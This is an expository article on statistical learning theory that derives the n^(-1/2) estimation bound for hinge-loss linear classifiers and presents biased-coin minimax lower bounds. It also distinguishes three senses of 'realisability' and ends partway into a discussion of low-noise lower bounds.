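# How fast surrogate risk minimisation learns: the n^(-1/2) rate, its worst case, and the assumption that the Bayes classifier is in the hypothesis class

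## Surrogate losses, excess risk and what a rate says

Surrogate risk minimisation is the usual way to train a classifier. The learning algorithm looks for the rule with the lowest average surrogate loss on the training examples, where the surrogate loss is a penalty that is easier to minimise than the number of mistakes. Support vector machines, logistic regression, boosting and most neural-network classifiers work this way. The standard guarantee in statistical learning theory has two parts. First, the average surrogate loss on new examples approaches the lowest value available within the chosen family of rules, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(-1/2), where n is the number of training examples. Second, the frequency of mistakes approaches the lowest that any rule could reach, provided the family is rich enough. This condition is called realisability, but authors use the word for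 several conditions that are not equivalent.

### Risk and the Bayes classifier

A binary classification problem has inputs x, labels y equal to +1 or −1, and an unknown probability distribution over pairs (X, Y). The learner sees n labelled examples drawn independently from that distribution. Most methods learn a scoring function f, which assigns a real number to each input, and predict the sign of the score. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the sign is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its expected value on a new example is the probability of a mistake, called the classification risk, R(f) = P(sign f(X) ≠ Y).

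Labels can be noisy, so two patients with identical scans may have different diagnoses. Let η(x) = P(Y=1|X=x) be the probability that the label at x is +1. The best prediction at x is the more likely label, which is +1 when η(x) is above 1/2 and −1 when it is below. The Bayes classifier makes this prediction at every x. It errs at x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes risk, R*.

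Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, equally likely, with η(a) = 0.9 and η(b) = 0.6. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 on both. It is wrong on a tenth of the a's and four tenths of the b's, so even someone who knows the distribution exactly can't get the risk below R* = ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.4 = 0.25. The other three classifiers predict −1 on b alone, on a alone, or on both, and their risks are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75. Their excess risks, meaning risk minus Bayes risk, are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The wrong sign at a adds four times as much excess risk as the wrong sign at b, because a mistaken sign at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error probability there. This amount is small when η(x) is near 1/2, which is also where the correct sign is hardest to learn.

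### Replacing the 0-1 loss

Choosing the f with the fewest mistakes on the sample is computationally difficult. A small change in the parameters of f usually flips no predicted sign, so the count of mistakes stays flat and then jumps. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, which gives a gradient method no direction in which to move. Linear classifiers split the input space with a flat boundary, and Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) recall in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that competing with the best one on arbitrary data is NP-hard in general. No efficient general algorithm therefore exists unless P = NP.

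Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *On the Rates of Convergence from Surrogate Risk Minimizers*, attribute the hardness of minimising the 0-1 loss to its non-convexity. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, more cautiously treat non-convexity as a possible source of the difficulty, not a proof of it. Their caution seems right, because when some linear classifier separates the sample perfectly, linear programming finds one efficiently even though the 0-1 loss is still non-convex.

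A surrogate loss φ replaces the 0-1 loss with a function of the margin m = y f(x). The margin is positive when the score f(x) has the right sign, and large when the score is also far from zero. Most of the theory concerns four surrogates. The table gives their values at a few margins, using natural logarithms and counting a zero score as a mistake.

| Loss | φ(m) | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
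|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is zero for margins of 1 or more. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily of the four. Ordinary least squares on labels of ±1 uses the squared loss, which rises again beyond a margin of 1, so a correct score of 2 has the same loss as a score of 0.

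All four are convex. If f is linear in its parameters, the average surrogate loss on a sample is also convex in those parameters, so any local minimum is global. Ben-David and colleagues remark that linear predictors, including kernel methods, are essentially the only case where this holds. A neural network's training objective is not convex in its weights, though a smooth surrogate still provides gradients. Surrogates also have a statistical benefit. Bartlett and colleagues point out that for some very rich classes one can bound the risk of the surrogate minimiser uniformly, while no such bound is possible for the function with the fewest training mistakes.

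The surrogate risk is R_φ(f) = E[φ(Y f(X))], and R_φ* is its lowest value over all measurable functions (those regular enough to have a risk). With the inputs a and b above, the hinge loss has R_φ* = 0.5, attained by a score of 1 on both inputs. The squared loss has R_φ* = 0.66, attained by scores of 0.8 on a and 0.2 on b. These values are not error rates, and comparing them with each other is meaningless. Both optimal scoring functions are positive on a and b, so both classify with the Bayes risk of 0.25. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if its pointwise minimiser always has the same sign as the Bayes classifier, and all four surrogates in the table are classification-calibrated.

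### Estimation error and approximation error

A learner does not search through all functions. It fixes a class F beforehand: linear functions with weights below a certain norm, say, or decision trees of a certain depth, or networks with one architecture. The empirical surrogate risk minimiser f̂ is the function in F with the smallest average surrogate loss on the sample, (1/n) Σ φ(y_i f(x_i)). Writing inf_F R for the lowest risk in F, or the value that risks in F approach if none attains it, the excess risk of f̂ splits into two parts:

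R(f̂) − R* = [R(f̂) − inf_F R] + [inf_F R − R*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having finite data. The second is the approximation error, which depends on the class and the distribution, not the sample.

Suppose input a is at x = 1 and input b is at x = −1, and let F contain only the lines through the origin, f(x) = wx. Any nonzero w gives a and b opposite signs, so F does not contain the Bayes classifier. The best choice is a positive w, which has risk 0.35 and therefore an approximation error of 0.10. An unlucky small sample might lead the learner to a negative w, which has risk 0.65. The excess risk is then 0.40, of which 0.30 is estimation error. More data makes a negative w less likely but does not reduce the approximation error. Adding an intercept, f(x) = wx + c, removes the approximation error.

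Enlarging the class can increase estimation error, however. In the lecture notes *Statistical Learning Theory*, Sutherland (2025) fits polynomials by least squares to noisy points around a cubic curve. A straight line has a mean squared error of 1.22 on test data, and a cubic has 0.34. A polynomial of degree 14 has a training error that rounds to zero but a test error of 778,473. The degree-14 class contains the true cubic, so its approximation error is zero and all of its excess error is estimation error. This example is regression, but in classification too, a class can contain the best possible predictor and still produce a terrible one at a given sample size.

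The same split applies to the surrogate risk, and there it is more useful. Driving the classification estimation error to zero is, in the worst case, as hard as minimising mistakes directly, so Bartlett and colleagues treat it as infeasible for typical classes. Efficient algorithms can often drive down the surrogate estimation error. Their analysis therefore bounds the excess classification risk by way of the surrogate:

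ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

Here ψ is a nondecreasing function computed from the loss. The right-hand side then splits into estimation and approximation error. Besides the errors from the finite sample and the limited class, replacing one loss with another adds a further error, which ψ measures.

### What O(n^(-1/2)) promises and hides

An error is O(n^(-1/2)) if there is a constant C such that the error is at most C/√n for all sufficiently large n. This is only an upper bound, so an error that falls like 1/n is also O(n^(-1/2)).

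A rate determines how much more data is needed to reduce the bound by a given factor. At n^(-1/2), halving the bound takes four times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. At 1/n, the same reductions take two and ten times as much data.

The constant can matter more than the exponent at realistic sample sizes. A bound of 20/√n on excess classification risk is vacuous up to n = 400, where it equals 1, and falls to 0.1 only at n = 40,000. A faster rate does not always give a smaller bound either, because 50/n exceeds 1/√n for every n below 2,500.

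Two further quantities usually sit inside C. The sample is random, so a guarantee has to allow for freak samples, and it has to cover whichever function in F the learner ends up choosing. A typical bound, which *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives for surrogate risk, limits the largest gap over all of F between the true surrogate risk and its average on the sample. Except with probability δ, that gap is at most

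2 L_φ Rad_n(F) + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here L_φ is the steepest slope of the surrogate, and B is a bound on the surrogate's size. Rad_n(F), the Rademacher complexity, measures how well functions in F can correlate with random signs on n inputs.

Requiring more confidence loosens the bound only slightly. With B = 1 and n = 1,000, the second term is 0.039 for a 5% chance of failure and 0.059 for a 0.1% chance. The size of the class can have a larger effect. For many fixed classes, such as linear functions with bounded weights and bounded inputs, Rad_n(F) falls like n^(-1/2), which gives the familiar rate. For richer classes it may fall more slowly or hardly at all, and a learner who enlarges F as data comes in cannot treat C as a constant.

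*A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (2022) notes that an n^(-1/2) rate for the excess surrogate risk carries over unchanged to the excess classification risk when the two are linked proportionally. With other links, the guaranteed rate for classification can be slower. The same paper says that n^(-1/2) is widely regarded as optimal, and that fairly mild conditions on label noise allow much faster rates.

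### Three assumptions under one name

Zero-error realisability is the assumption that some f in F makes no mistakes on the distribution, R(f) = 0. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) defines the term this way, requiring that a deterministic model in the class labels the points. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) likewise requires a hypothesis with zero expected risk. The assumption restricts the distribution as well as the class, since it excludes label noise. For example, if η(a) = 0.9 and η(b) = 0.6, no F satisfies it.

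Classifier realisability is the assumption that some f in F has the same sign as the Bayes classifier at every x, except where η(x) = 1/2 and either sign is optimal. It places no limit on label noise. Ben-David and colleagues refer to a condition of this kind when they say that, for linear prediction, classification calibration is relevant only if the Bayes predictor is exactly linear.

Surrogate realisability is the assumption that inf_F R_φ = R_φ*, so that F does as well on the surrogate as the set of all measurable functions. Whether it holds depends on the class F, the distribution and the loss φ. *Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning* (2012) assumes a version in which F contains the function f* that minimises the surrogate risk over all functions. It leaves the case where f* is outside F as an open problem for active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have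 labelled.

Researchers often call all three conditions "realisability", or switch from one to another without saying so. Zhang and colleagues assume that the Bayes optimal classifier lies in F, which is classifier realisability. They then restate this, "in other words", as the equality of the two surrogate minima, which is a different condition, surrogate realisability.

These differences affect the expected rates. For classes of finite VC dimension (the largest number of points a class can label in every possible way), *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?* cites a rate of √(log n / n) when one of the classes contains a Bayes decision function. If the distribution also has no noise, minimising training mistakes over a single such class achieves a rate of 1/n.

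The three versions of the assumption also differ in how believable they are. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, describe realisability as a strong assumption that typically fails in practice. They are criticising work that uses the zero-error version, which a single ambiguous input violates, so their remark is poor evidence against the other two.

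## A linear classifier trained with the hinge loss: deriving the n^(-1/2) bound

For linear classifiers with bounded weights, the n^(-1/2) guarantee has a short proof with explicit constants. The scoring function is f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of a weight vector w and the input x. Every input has length |x| ≤ 1, and F consists of the functions with |w| ≤ B, where B now limits the weights rather than the loss. Scores therefore lie between −B and B, so the surrogate, the hinge loss, lies between 0 and 1 + B.

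The narrower the gap between the two labels, the larger B, the limit on the weight vector's length, must be to allow a hinge loss of zero. For example, suppose a flat boundary through the origin separates the labels, and the closest input is 0.1 away from it. A weight vector perpendicular to that boundary needs length 10 to give every input a margin of at least 1, and so a hinge loss of zero.

Sutherland (2024), in *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, gives an argument for general bounded losses. Applied to the hinge loss, it shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample,

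R_φ(f̂) − inf_F R_φ ≤ 2B/√n + (1 + B) √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

The term 2B/√n comes from the size of the class, and the other term allows for unrepresentative samples.

### Splitting the error into three differences

Let f_F be the function in F with the lowest surrogate risk, and let R̂_φ(f) be the average hinge loss of f on the sample. Adding and subtracting two sample averages gives

R_φ(f̂) − R_φ(f_F) = [R_φ(f̂) − R̂_φ(f̂)] + [R̂_φ(f̂) − R̂_φ(f_F)] + [R̂_φ(f_F) − R_φ(f_F)]

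The middle difference is at most zero, because no function in F has a smaller average loss on the sample than f̂. The outer differences each compare a function's true risk with its sample average. Neither can exceed the largest such gap over the class, so

R_φ(f̂) − R_φ(f_F) ≤ 2 sup_F |R_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)|

where sup_F means the largest value over F. The only fact about the learning algorithm in this argument is that it minimises the training loss. If it stops early, with a training loss 0.01 above the minimum, the bound grows by 0.01.

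The factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary. The function f_F does not depend on the sample, so its sample average is much easier to control than that of f̂. Treating the two functions separately gives the smaller constants in the final bound.

### Why a bound for one function is not enough

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for a single function chosen in advance. If n independent values lie in an interval of length c, their average exceeds its expectation by more than c√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) with probability at most δ, and the same bound holds for falling short by more than this amount. The hinge loss with B = 10 has c = 11, so this deviation is 0.135 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

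This doesn't work for f̂, because f̂ depends on the whole sample, so its losses on the training examples are not independent. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess the labels of the same ten examples by flipping coins. Any one of them gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one does is 62%. When that happens, a learner who picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes gets a training error of zero from a rule whose true risk is 1/2.

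The usual remedy is to show that sample averages are close to true risks for every function in F at once, which is called uniform convergence. The bound then covers f̂ however the learner chose it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis founded this approach in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971), with results they had drafted in 1966. They started from Bernoulli's theorem, that the relative frequency of one event approaches its probability, and looked for conditions under which this happens uniformly over a class of events.

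Uniform convergence does not always hold. One of their examples is the class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. If points are drawn uniformly from that interval, then for a sample of any size there is a union of tiny open intervals that contains every sample point and has almost no total length. The relative frequency of this union is 1, but its probability is nearly 0.

For a class of N functions, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound are enough. The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Sutherland allows each function a probability δ/(N+1) of having a true risk far above its sample average. One more share of δ/(N+1) covers the chance that f_F looks much worse on the sample than it is. The shares add up to δ, and the estimation error is at most

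c √((2/n) ln((N+1)/δ))

The bound grows slowly with the number of functions N, because N appears only inside a logarithm. With c = 11, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.49 for a thousand functions and 0.64 for a million.

Every hypothesis class stored on a computer is, in a sense, finite. Sutherland applies the formula to the 0-1 loss of a 100-megabyte network, which can take at most 2^800,000,000 forms. It would take about 28 billion examples to guarantee an estimation error of at most 0.2 with a probability of only one half. The union bound is loose here because it treats two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one weight as unrelated, although they make almost the same mistakes.

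### Infinite classes and the cost of dimension

One way to handle an infinite class is to cover it with a fine grid, apply the union bound to the grid points, and use the smoothness of the loss to extend the bound to the points between them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension d, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. For logistic regression with B = 10, d = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound Sutherland derives this way is about 6.1. This is useless because predicting a score of zero everywhere has a logistic loss of only 0.69.

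Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways in which a class can divide a sample. Their growth function m(r) is the largest number of distinct subsets that the events in the class pick out from r points. They proved that it has only two kinds of behaviour. Either m(r) = 2^r for every r, or m(r) is at most r^k + 1 for some fixed k. For half-spaces in d dimensions, k can be d. The probability that some relative frequency is off by more than ε is at most

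4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

once n is at least 2/ε². The exponential eventually beats any power of n, so uniform convergence follows without any assumption about the distribution.

This bound still depends heavily on dimension. For half-spaces in 100 dimensions, it requires about 1.2 million examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that every frequency is within 0.1 of its probability. In 1,000 dimensions, it requires about 14 million. The bound for linear functions with |w| ≤ B does not depend on dimension, because its proof uses random signs instead of counting.

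### A second sample and random signs

The quantity to control is the expected value of the largest gap, E sup_F [R_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)]. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, which the learner never sees. Statisticians call it a ghost sample. Let R̂′_φ(f) be the average loss of f on it. For any fixed f, the expected value of R̂′_φ(f) is the true risk, so

E sup_F [R_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)] ≤ E sup_F [R̂′_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)]

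The right-hand side is larger because it allows the choice of the worst f to depend on both samples.

Now pair the examples, the i-th of one sample with the i-th of the other. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no probability. Flip a fair coin for each pair and swap on tails. This multiplies the i-th difference of losses by a random sign σ_i, equal to +1 or −1, and leaves the expectation as it was. Splitting the result into one part for each sample gives

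E sup_F [R_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)] ≤ 2 E sup_F (1/n) Σ σ_i φ(y_i f(x_i))

This step is called symmetrisation. The expectation on the right, without the factor of 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, Rad_n(φ∘F). It is 0 for a class with a single function, because the signs average out, and 1 for a class whose values can form every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared two half-samples and shuffled examples between them before counting subsets. Three decades later, Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, kept the comparison but measured the class by its correlation with random signs instead of counting subsets. They built on work by several authors, including Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko, who had proved similar bounds in terms of margins. Bartlett and Mendelson showed that such bounds are never much worse than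 those from counting. They can be considerably better, because the complexity depends on the inputs that actually occur.

One sample and one draw of the signs are also enough to estimate the complexity accurately. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that computing the estimate requires maximising over F, which is hard for most interesting classes. For linear functions, the maximisation takes only one line of algebra.

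### Removing the loss and measuring the linear class

The complexity so far concerns the losses φ(y f(x)), and the next step reduces it to the complexity of F itself. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. The hinge loss has L = 1. The contraction lemma, which Bartlett and Mendelson credit to Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand, limits how much such a loss can add to the complexity. In the form that Sutherland proves, it reads

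Rad_n(φ∘F) ≤ L · Rad_n(F)

The proof replaces the losses one example at a time. Fix the sample and every sign except σ_1. Write v_1 for the margin of f on example 1, and A(f) for the sum of the terms from the other examples. Averaging over the two values of σ_1 gives

½ sup [φ(v_1) − φ(v_1′) + A(f) + A(f′)]

where f and f′ range separately over F, and v_1′ is the margin of f′. The difference φ(v_1) − φ(v_1′) is at most L|v_1 − v_1′|. Exchanging f and f′ leaves A(f) + A(f′) unchanged, so one can always name them so that v_1 is the larger margin and drop the absolute value. What remains is exactly the average for a problem with L·v_1 in place of φ(v_1). Repeating this for all n examples removes φ everywhere. The labels go too, because a random sign multiplied by y_i is still a random sign.

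For linear functions, the rest is a calculation:

n · Rad_n(F) = E sup_{|w| ≤ B} ⟨w, Σ σ_i x_i⟩ = B · E|Σ σ_i x_i| ≤ B √(Σ |x_i|²) ≤ B√n

The best w has length B and points in the same direction as the sum Σ σ_i x_i, which gives the second equality. The first inequality holds because the average length of the sum is at most its root-mean-square length. In the squared length, the products σ_i σ_j with i ≠ j average to zero, leaving only the n terms |x_i|². Dividing by n gives Rad_n(F) ≤ B/√n.

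The square root comes from the sum Σ σ_i x_i, which is the end point of a random walk whose i-th step is x_i, taken forwards or backwards at random. After n steps of length 1, the end point is typically about √n from the start, in any number of dimensions. The distance is exactly √n if the inputs are all at right angles to each other and averages about 0.80√n if they are all identical, so the estimate is close to tight in both cases.

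### The high-probability bound and its numbers

Symmetrisation controls the largest gap on average over samples. For a statement about the sample at hand, the gap also has to stay near its average. Replacing one training example changes every function's average loss by at most (1 + B)/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most (1 + B)/n as well. McDiarmid's inequality, an extension of Hoeffding's to functions of this kind, then shows that with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

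sup_F [R_φ(f) − R̂_φ(f)] ≤ 2B/√n + (1 + B) √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

This bound applies to f̂. For f_F, we use Hoeffding's inequality with the remaining failure probability δ/2, which adds another (1 + B)√(ln(2/δ) / 2n). The sum is the bound stated at the start.

With δ = 0.05, the bound has the following values.

| n | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 4.74 |
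| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The weight vector w = 0 gives every input a score of zero and a hinge loss of 1, without any data. Hinge risk is never negative, so the estimation error of w = 0 is at most 1. For B = 10, the bound on the estimation error of f̂ falls below 1 only after about 2,500 examples. If the best function in F has a hinge risk of 0.3, the bound on the hinge risk of f̂ is 0.8 at n = 10,000, a modest improvement on no training. At a million examples it is 0.35, close enough to 0.3 to be informative.

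Raising B lets the classifier fit data with a narrower gap between the labels, but a weight limit ten times as large requires roughly a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. This is another instance of the trade-off between approximation and estimation error.

More than half of the bound comes from the allowance for an unlucky sample. At B = 10 and n = 10,000, the allowance contributes 0.30 and the class contributes 0.20. The allowance is large because it uses the full range of the loss, 0 to 11, although a sensible classifier rarely has losses near 11. On average over samples, the estimation error is at most 2B/√n, which is 0.20 here.

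Other derivations give the same rate with different constants. Huang, in *Bounding the excess φ-risk*, bounds both outer differences by the largest two-sided gap and obtains 4L · Rad_n(F), where Sutherland's argument gives 2L · Rad_n(F). Rigollet and Zhang (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, obtain 8L · Rad_n(F). Their version of the contraction lemma adds another factor of 2 and requires φ(0) = 0, so they first subtract 1 from the loss. These constants depend partly on which inequalities the author used, so choosing a sample size by them would be a mistake.

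The method is still commonly used. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a Rademacher bound of this form to estimating a model's expected loss on each input, and calls it the standard uniform convergence result.

Better constants would not improve the exponent in this bound. Bartlett and colleagues note that the expected largest gap over any nontrivial class can fall no faster than n^(-1/2), so this argument can give "the wrong rate" when f̂ improves faster. Their example is a small class containing a function with zero surrogate risk, where the estimation error should fall like log n / n. The largest gap is taken over all of F, including functions that a learner with plenty of data would never choose. Localised versions of the argument exclude these functions and can prove fast rates. Whether any learner can beat n^(-1/2) on every distribution is a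 separate question that requires lower bounds.

### How the choice of loss enters

For a loss with Lipschitz constant L and range c on scores between −B and B, the same steps give

2LB/√n + c √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

Bartlett and colleagues list the constants on this interval as e^B for the exponential loss and 2(B + 1) for the squared loss. The table shows the consequences for B = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Loss | L | Range c | Bound at n = 10,000 | Examples for a bound of 0.5 |
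|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 10 | 0.47 | 8,900 |
| Hinge | 1 | 11 | 0.50 | 10,000 |
| Squared | 22 | 121 | 7.7 | 2.4 million |
| Exponential | 22,026 | 22,026 | 5,004 | 1 trillion |

The exponential loss also starts at 1, so a bound of 5,004 is uninformative. All four losses have the n^(-1/2) rate, but the hinge and exponential losses differ by a factor of a hundred million in the number of examples their bounds require.

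The exponential loss may need fewer than the trillion examples these figures suggest, because the contraction lemma applies the loss's steepest slope at every margin. The slope reaches e^10 only at a margin of −10, where the classifier is confident and wrong. The two losses also have similar bounds when scores stay small. With B = 1, the bound is 11.8/√n for the exponential loss and 7.4/√n for the hinge loss. Rigollet and Zhang restrict scores to the interval from −1 to 1, where the Lipschitz constants are e and 1, so the choice of loss seems to matter little in their treatment.

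### Where the dimension went

The final bound does not depend on the dimension d, and it holds even in infinitely many dimensions. Bartlett and Mendelson prove the corresponding result for kernel methods, which are linear in a feature space that may be infinite-dimensional. For logistic regression in 1,000 dimensions, the random-signs argument gives the 0.47 in the table, compared with 6.1 from the grid argument.

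The bound can still depend on dimension through the length of the inputs. An image with 784 pixels, each between −1 and 1, can have length 28. Dividing all the inputs by 28 ensures |x| ≤ 1, but the weights must then be 28 times longer to produce the same scores, so B rises by the same factor. Sutherland shows that the average complexity is at most B√(E|x|²/n) even for inputs of unbounded length. For standard Gaussian inputs, E|x|² equals d, so this becomes B√(d/n).

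The bound depends on dimension differently when the weights are limited in other ways. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, consider weights whose absolute values sum to at most W and inputs whose d coordinates each lie between −1 and 1. The complexity is at most W√(2 ln(2d)/n). Going from a thousand coordinates to a million raises this bound by less than 40%, which helps to explain why the constraint suits problems with very many features of which only a few matter.

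The hinge loss of a linear classifier avoids a dependence on the dimension because w affects it only through the single number ⟨w, x⟩, which allows the contraction lemma to remove the loss. In stochastic convex optimisation, the general problem of minimising an expected loss that is convex in w, w need not enter through an inner product, and uniform convergence depends on the dimension even when the weights and the slope of the loss are bounded. Suppose the loss is Σ z_j w_j², where z is a string of d random bits and |w| ≤ 1. With ten examples and d = 10,000, about ten coordinates of z will be zero in every example. Putting all the weight on one of them gives an average loss of 0 on the sample but a true risk of 1/2. In harder constructions, the number of examples needed for uniform convergence grows in proportion to d.

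Learning may still be possible when uniform convergence fails. In the example with random bits, w = 0 has zero loss, and a learner could choose it. More generally, an online algorithm can take the examples one at a time, adjust w after each, and output the average of its weight vectors. Its guarantee depends on its regret, which is its total loss along the way minus that of the best fixed w, and not on the largest gap over F. For the linear hinge problem, Kakade and colleagues cite a regret bound of B√n. Dividing by n gives an expected estimation error of at most B/√n, half the 2B/√n bound for f̂. They attribute the factor of 2 to symmetrisation. In the general convex problem, the same method achieves the n^(-1/2) rate with no dependence on dimension.

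## A biased coin: in what sense n^(-1/2) is the worst case

The bound for linear classifiers shows that a rate of n^(-1/2) is achievable, but not that it is the best possible. An example with a single input and a noisy label shows that no learner can guarantee a faster rate for every distribution.

Suppose every example has the same input and its label is the flip of a biased coin. P(Y=1) is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, and the learner does not know which. The class contains two classifiers, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1. The better one has risk 1/2 − ε and the other has risk 1/2 + ε, so the wrong choice has excess risk 2ε.

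A few tosses are enough to tell which way a strongly biased coin leans, and choosing the wrong side of a nearly fair coin, though hard to avoid, adds almost nothing to the error rate, so the hardest coins lie in between. The number of +1 labels in n tosses has a standard deviation of about √n/2, and a bias of ε moves its average away from n/2 by nε. The two are of similar size when ε is of order 1/√n. The learner then often chooses wrongly, which raises its error rate by an amount of order 1/√n.

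### The two-point argument

Let P₊(s) and P₋(s) be the probabilities of a sequence s of n labels under the two coins. After seeing s, the learner predicts one label, which is the wrong choice under one of the coins. Its error probabilities under the two coins therefore add up to at least

Σ min(P₊(s), P₋(s))

where the sum runs over all sequences. This is the overlap between the two distributions. Rogers (2018), in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*, bounds it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P₊/P₋) under P₊. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

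(Σ √(P₊P₋))² ≤ Σ min(P₊, P₋) · Σ max(P₊, P₋) ≤ 2 Σ min(P₊, P₋)

The last step holds because the larger of two probabilities is at most their sum. By Jensen's inequality, the left-hand side is at least e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence for the whole sample. The overlap is therefore at least ½e^(−D), and the larger of the two error probabilities is at least ¼e^(−D). This bound is a form of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and holds for every learner, including randomised ones.

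For a single toss, the KL divergence is 2ε ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)), or about 8ε² when ε is small. Divergences of independent tosses add up, so D is about 8nε². Multiplying the error probability by the cost 2ε shows that, under one of the coins, the expected excess risk is at least about

(ε/2) e^(−8nε²)

This expression is largest at ε = 1/(4√n), where D is about 1/2. The learner then errs with probability at least ¼e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.152 under one of the coins, and its expected excess risk is at least about 0.076/√n.

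With 100 examples, the two coins have P(Y=1) = 0.525 and 0.475, and the lower bound on the expected excess risk is 0.0076. The obvious strategy, predicting whichever label is more common in the sample, picks the less likely label about 31% of the time, so its expected excess risk is 0.015.

The constant 0.076 is smaller than it needs to be. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality with Pinsker's inequality, which is sharper for divergences below about 1.59. Since D is 1/2 here, Pinsker's inequality raises the bound to 0.125/√n. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, found that the exact constant for large n is 0.16997. The hardest coin has ε ≈ 0.376/√n. No learner has a lower worst-case risk than the majority vote, which minimises training mistakes.

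### Realisability does not remove the worst case

For either coin, the Bayes classifier is one of the two classifiers in the class, so classifier realisability holds and the approximation error is zero. The learner's only difficulty is choosing between the two classifiers.

Assuming surrogate realisability for the hinge loss does not help either. Suppose the learner may choose any constant score c between −1 and 1. If the coin favours +1, the hinge risk of c is 1 − 2εc. Its minimum is 1 − 2ε, at c = 1, and no measurable function has a lower hinge risk. A score of −1 has a hinge risk of 1 + 2ε, so its excess hinge risk is 4ε, twice its excess classification risk. Choosing an intermediate score does not avoid the problem. The hinge risk is linear between −1 and 1, so a score of c has the same expected hinge risk as a random choice between −1 and 1 with mean c. The expected excess hinge risk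 is therefore at least about 0.15/√n under one of the coins.

The excess risk of the squared loss instead falls like 1/n on the same coins. But the sign of its minimiser is still the majority vote, so it classifies no better.

### Many coins and the VC dimension

A larger class allows a larger lower bound. Suppose F has VC dimension V, so there are V inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Give each of these inputs probability 1/V and its own coin, biased one way or the other by ε. The learner sees about n/V tosses of each coin, and the tosses of one coin contain no information about the others.

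The two-point argument now applies to each coin with n/V in place of n. The number of tosses varies from coin to coin, but this does not weaken the bound, because the average of the convex function e^(−x) is at least its value at the average x. With ε = ¼√(V/n), the excess risk averaged over the 2^V ways of biasing the coins is at least about 0.076√(V/n), so it is at least that large for at least one of them.

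Kontorovich and Pinelis show that the exact constant for this problem is again 0.16997 when n/V is large. Earlier work obtained a constant of 0.125 by different methods. The Kontorovich and Pinelis bound is also accurate for small samples, since the constant is already at least 0.1676 with five examples and two coins. For a class of VC dimension 100, no learner can guarantee an expected excess risk of 0.01 with fewer than about 29,000 examples.

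The upper bound of 2B/√n for linear classifiers with weights of length at most B is consistent with the lower bound, even though it contains no V. If the V coins are placed at perpendicular inputs of length 1, the weight vector needs length √V to give each coin a score of 1 or −1. Setting B = √V turns the upper bound into 2√(V/n). The lower bound on the excess hinge risk is twice 0.17√(V/n), or 0.34B/√n. The upper bound derived in the previous section therefore depends correctly on both B and n, and a better analysis could improve its constant by a factor of at most about six.

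### When the best classifier makes few mistakes

These coins are nearly fair, so even the best classifier errs almost half the time. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, asked how the lower bound changes when the best risk in the class is a smaller number L. They used coins to label V − 1 rare inputs and gave the remaining probability to one input whose label never varies.

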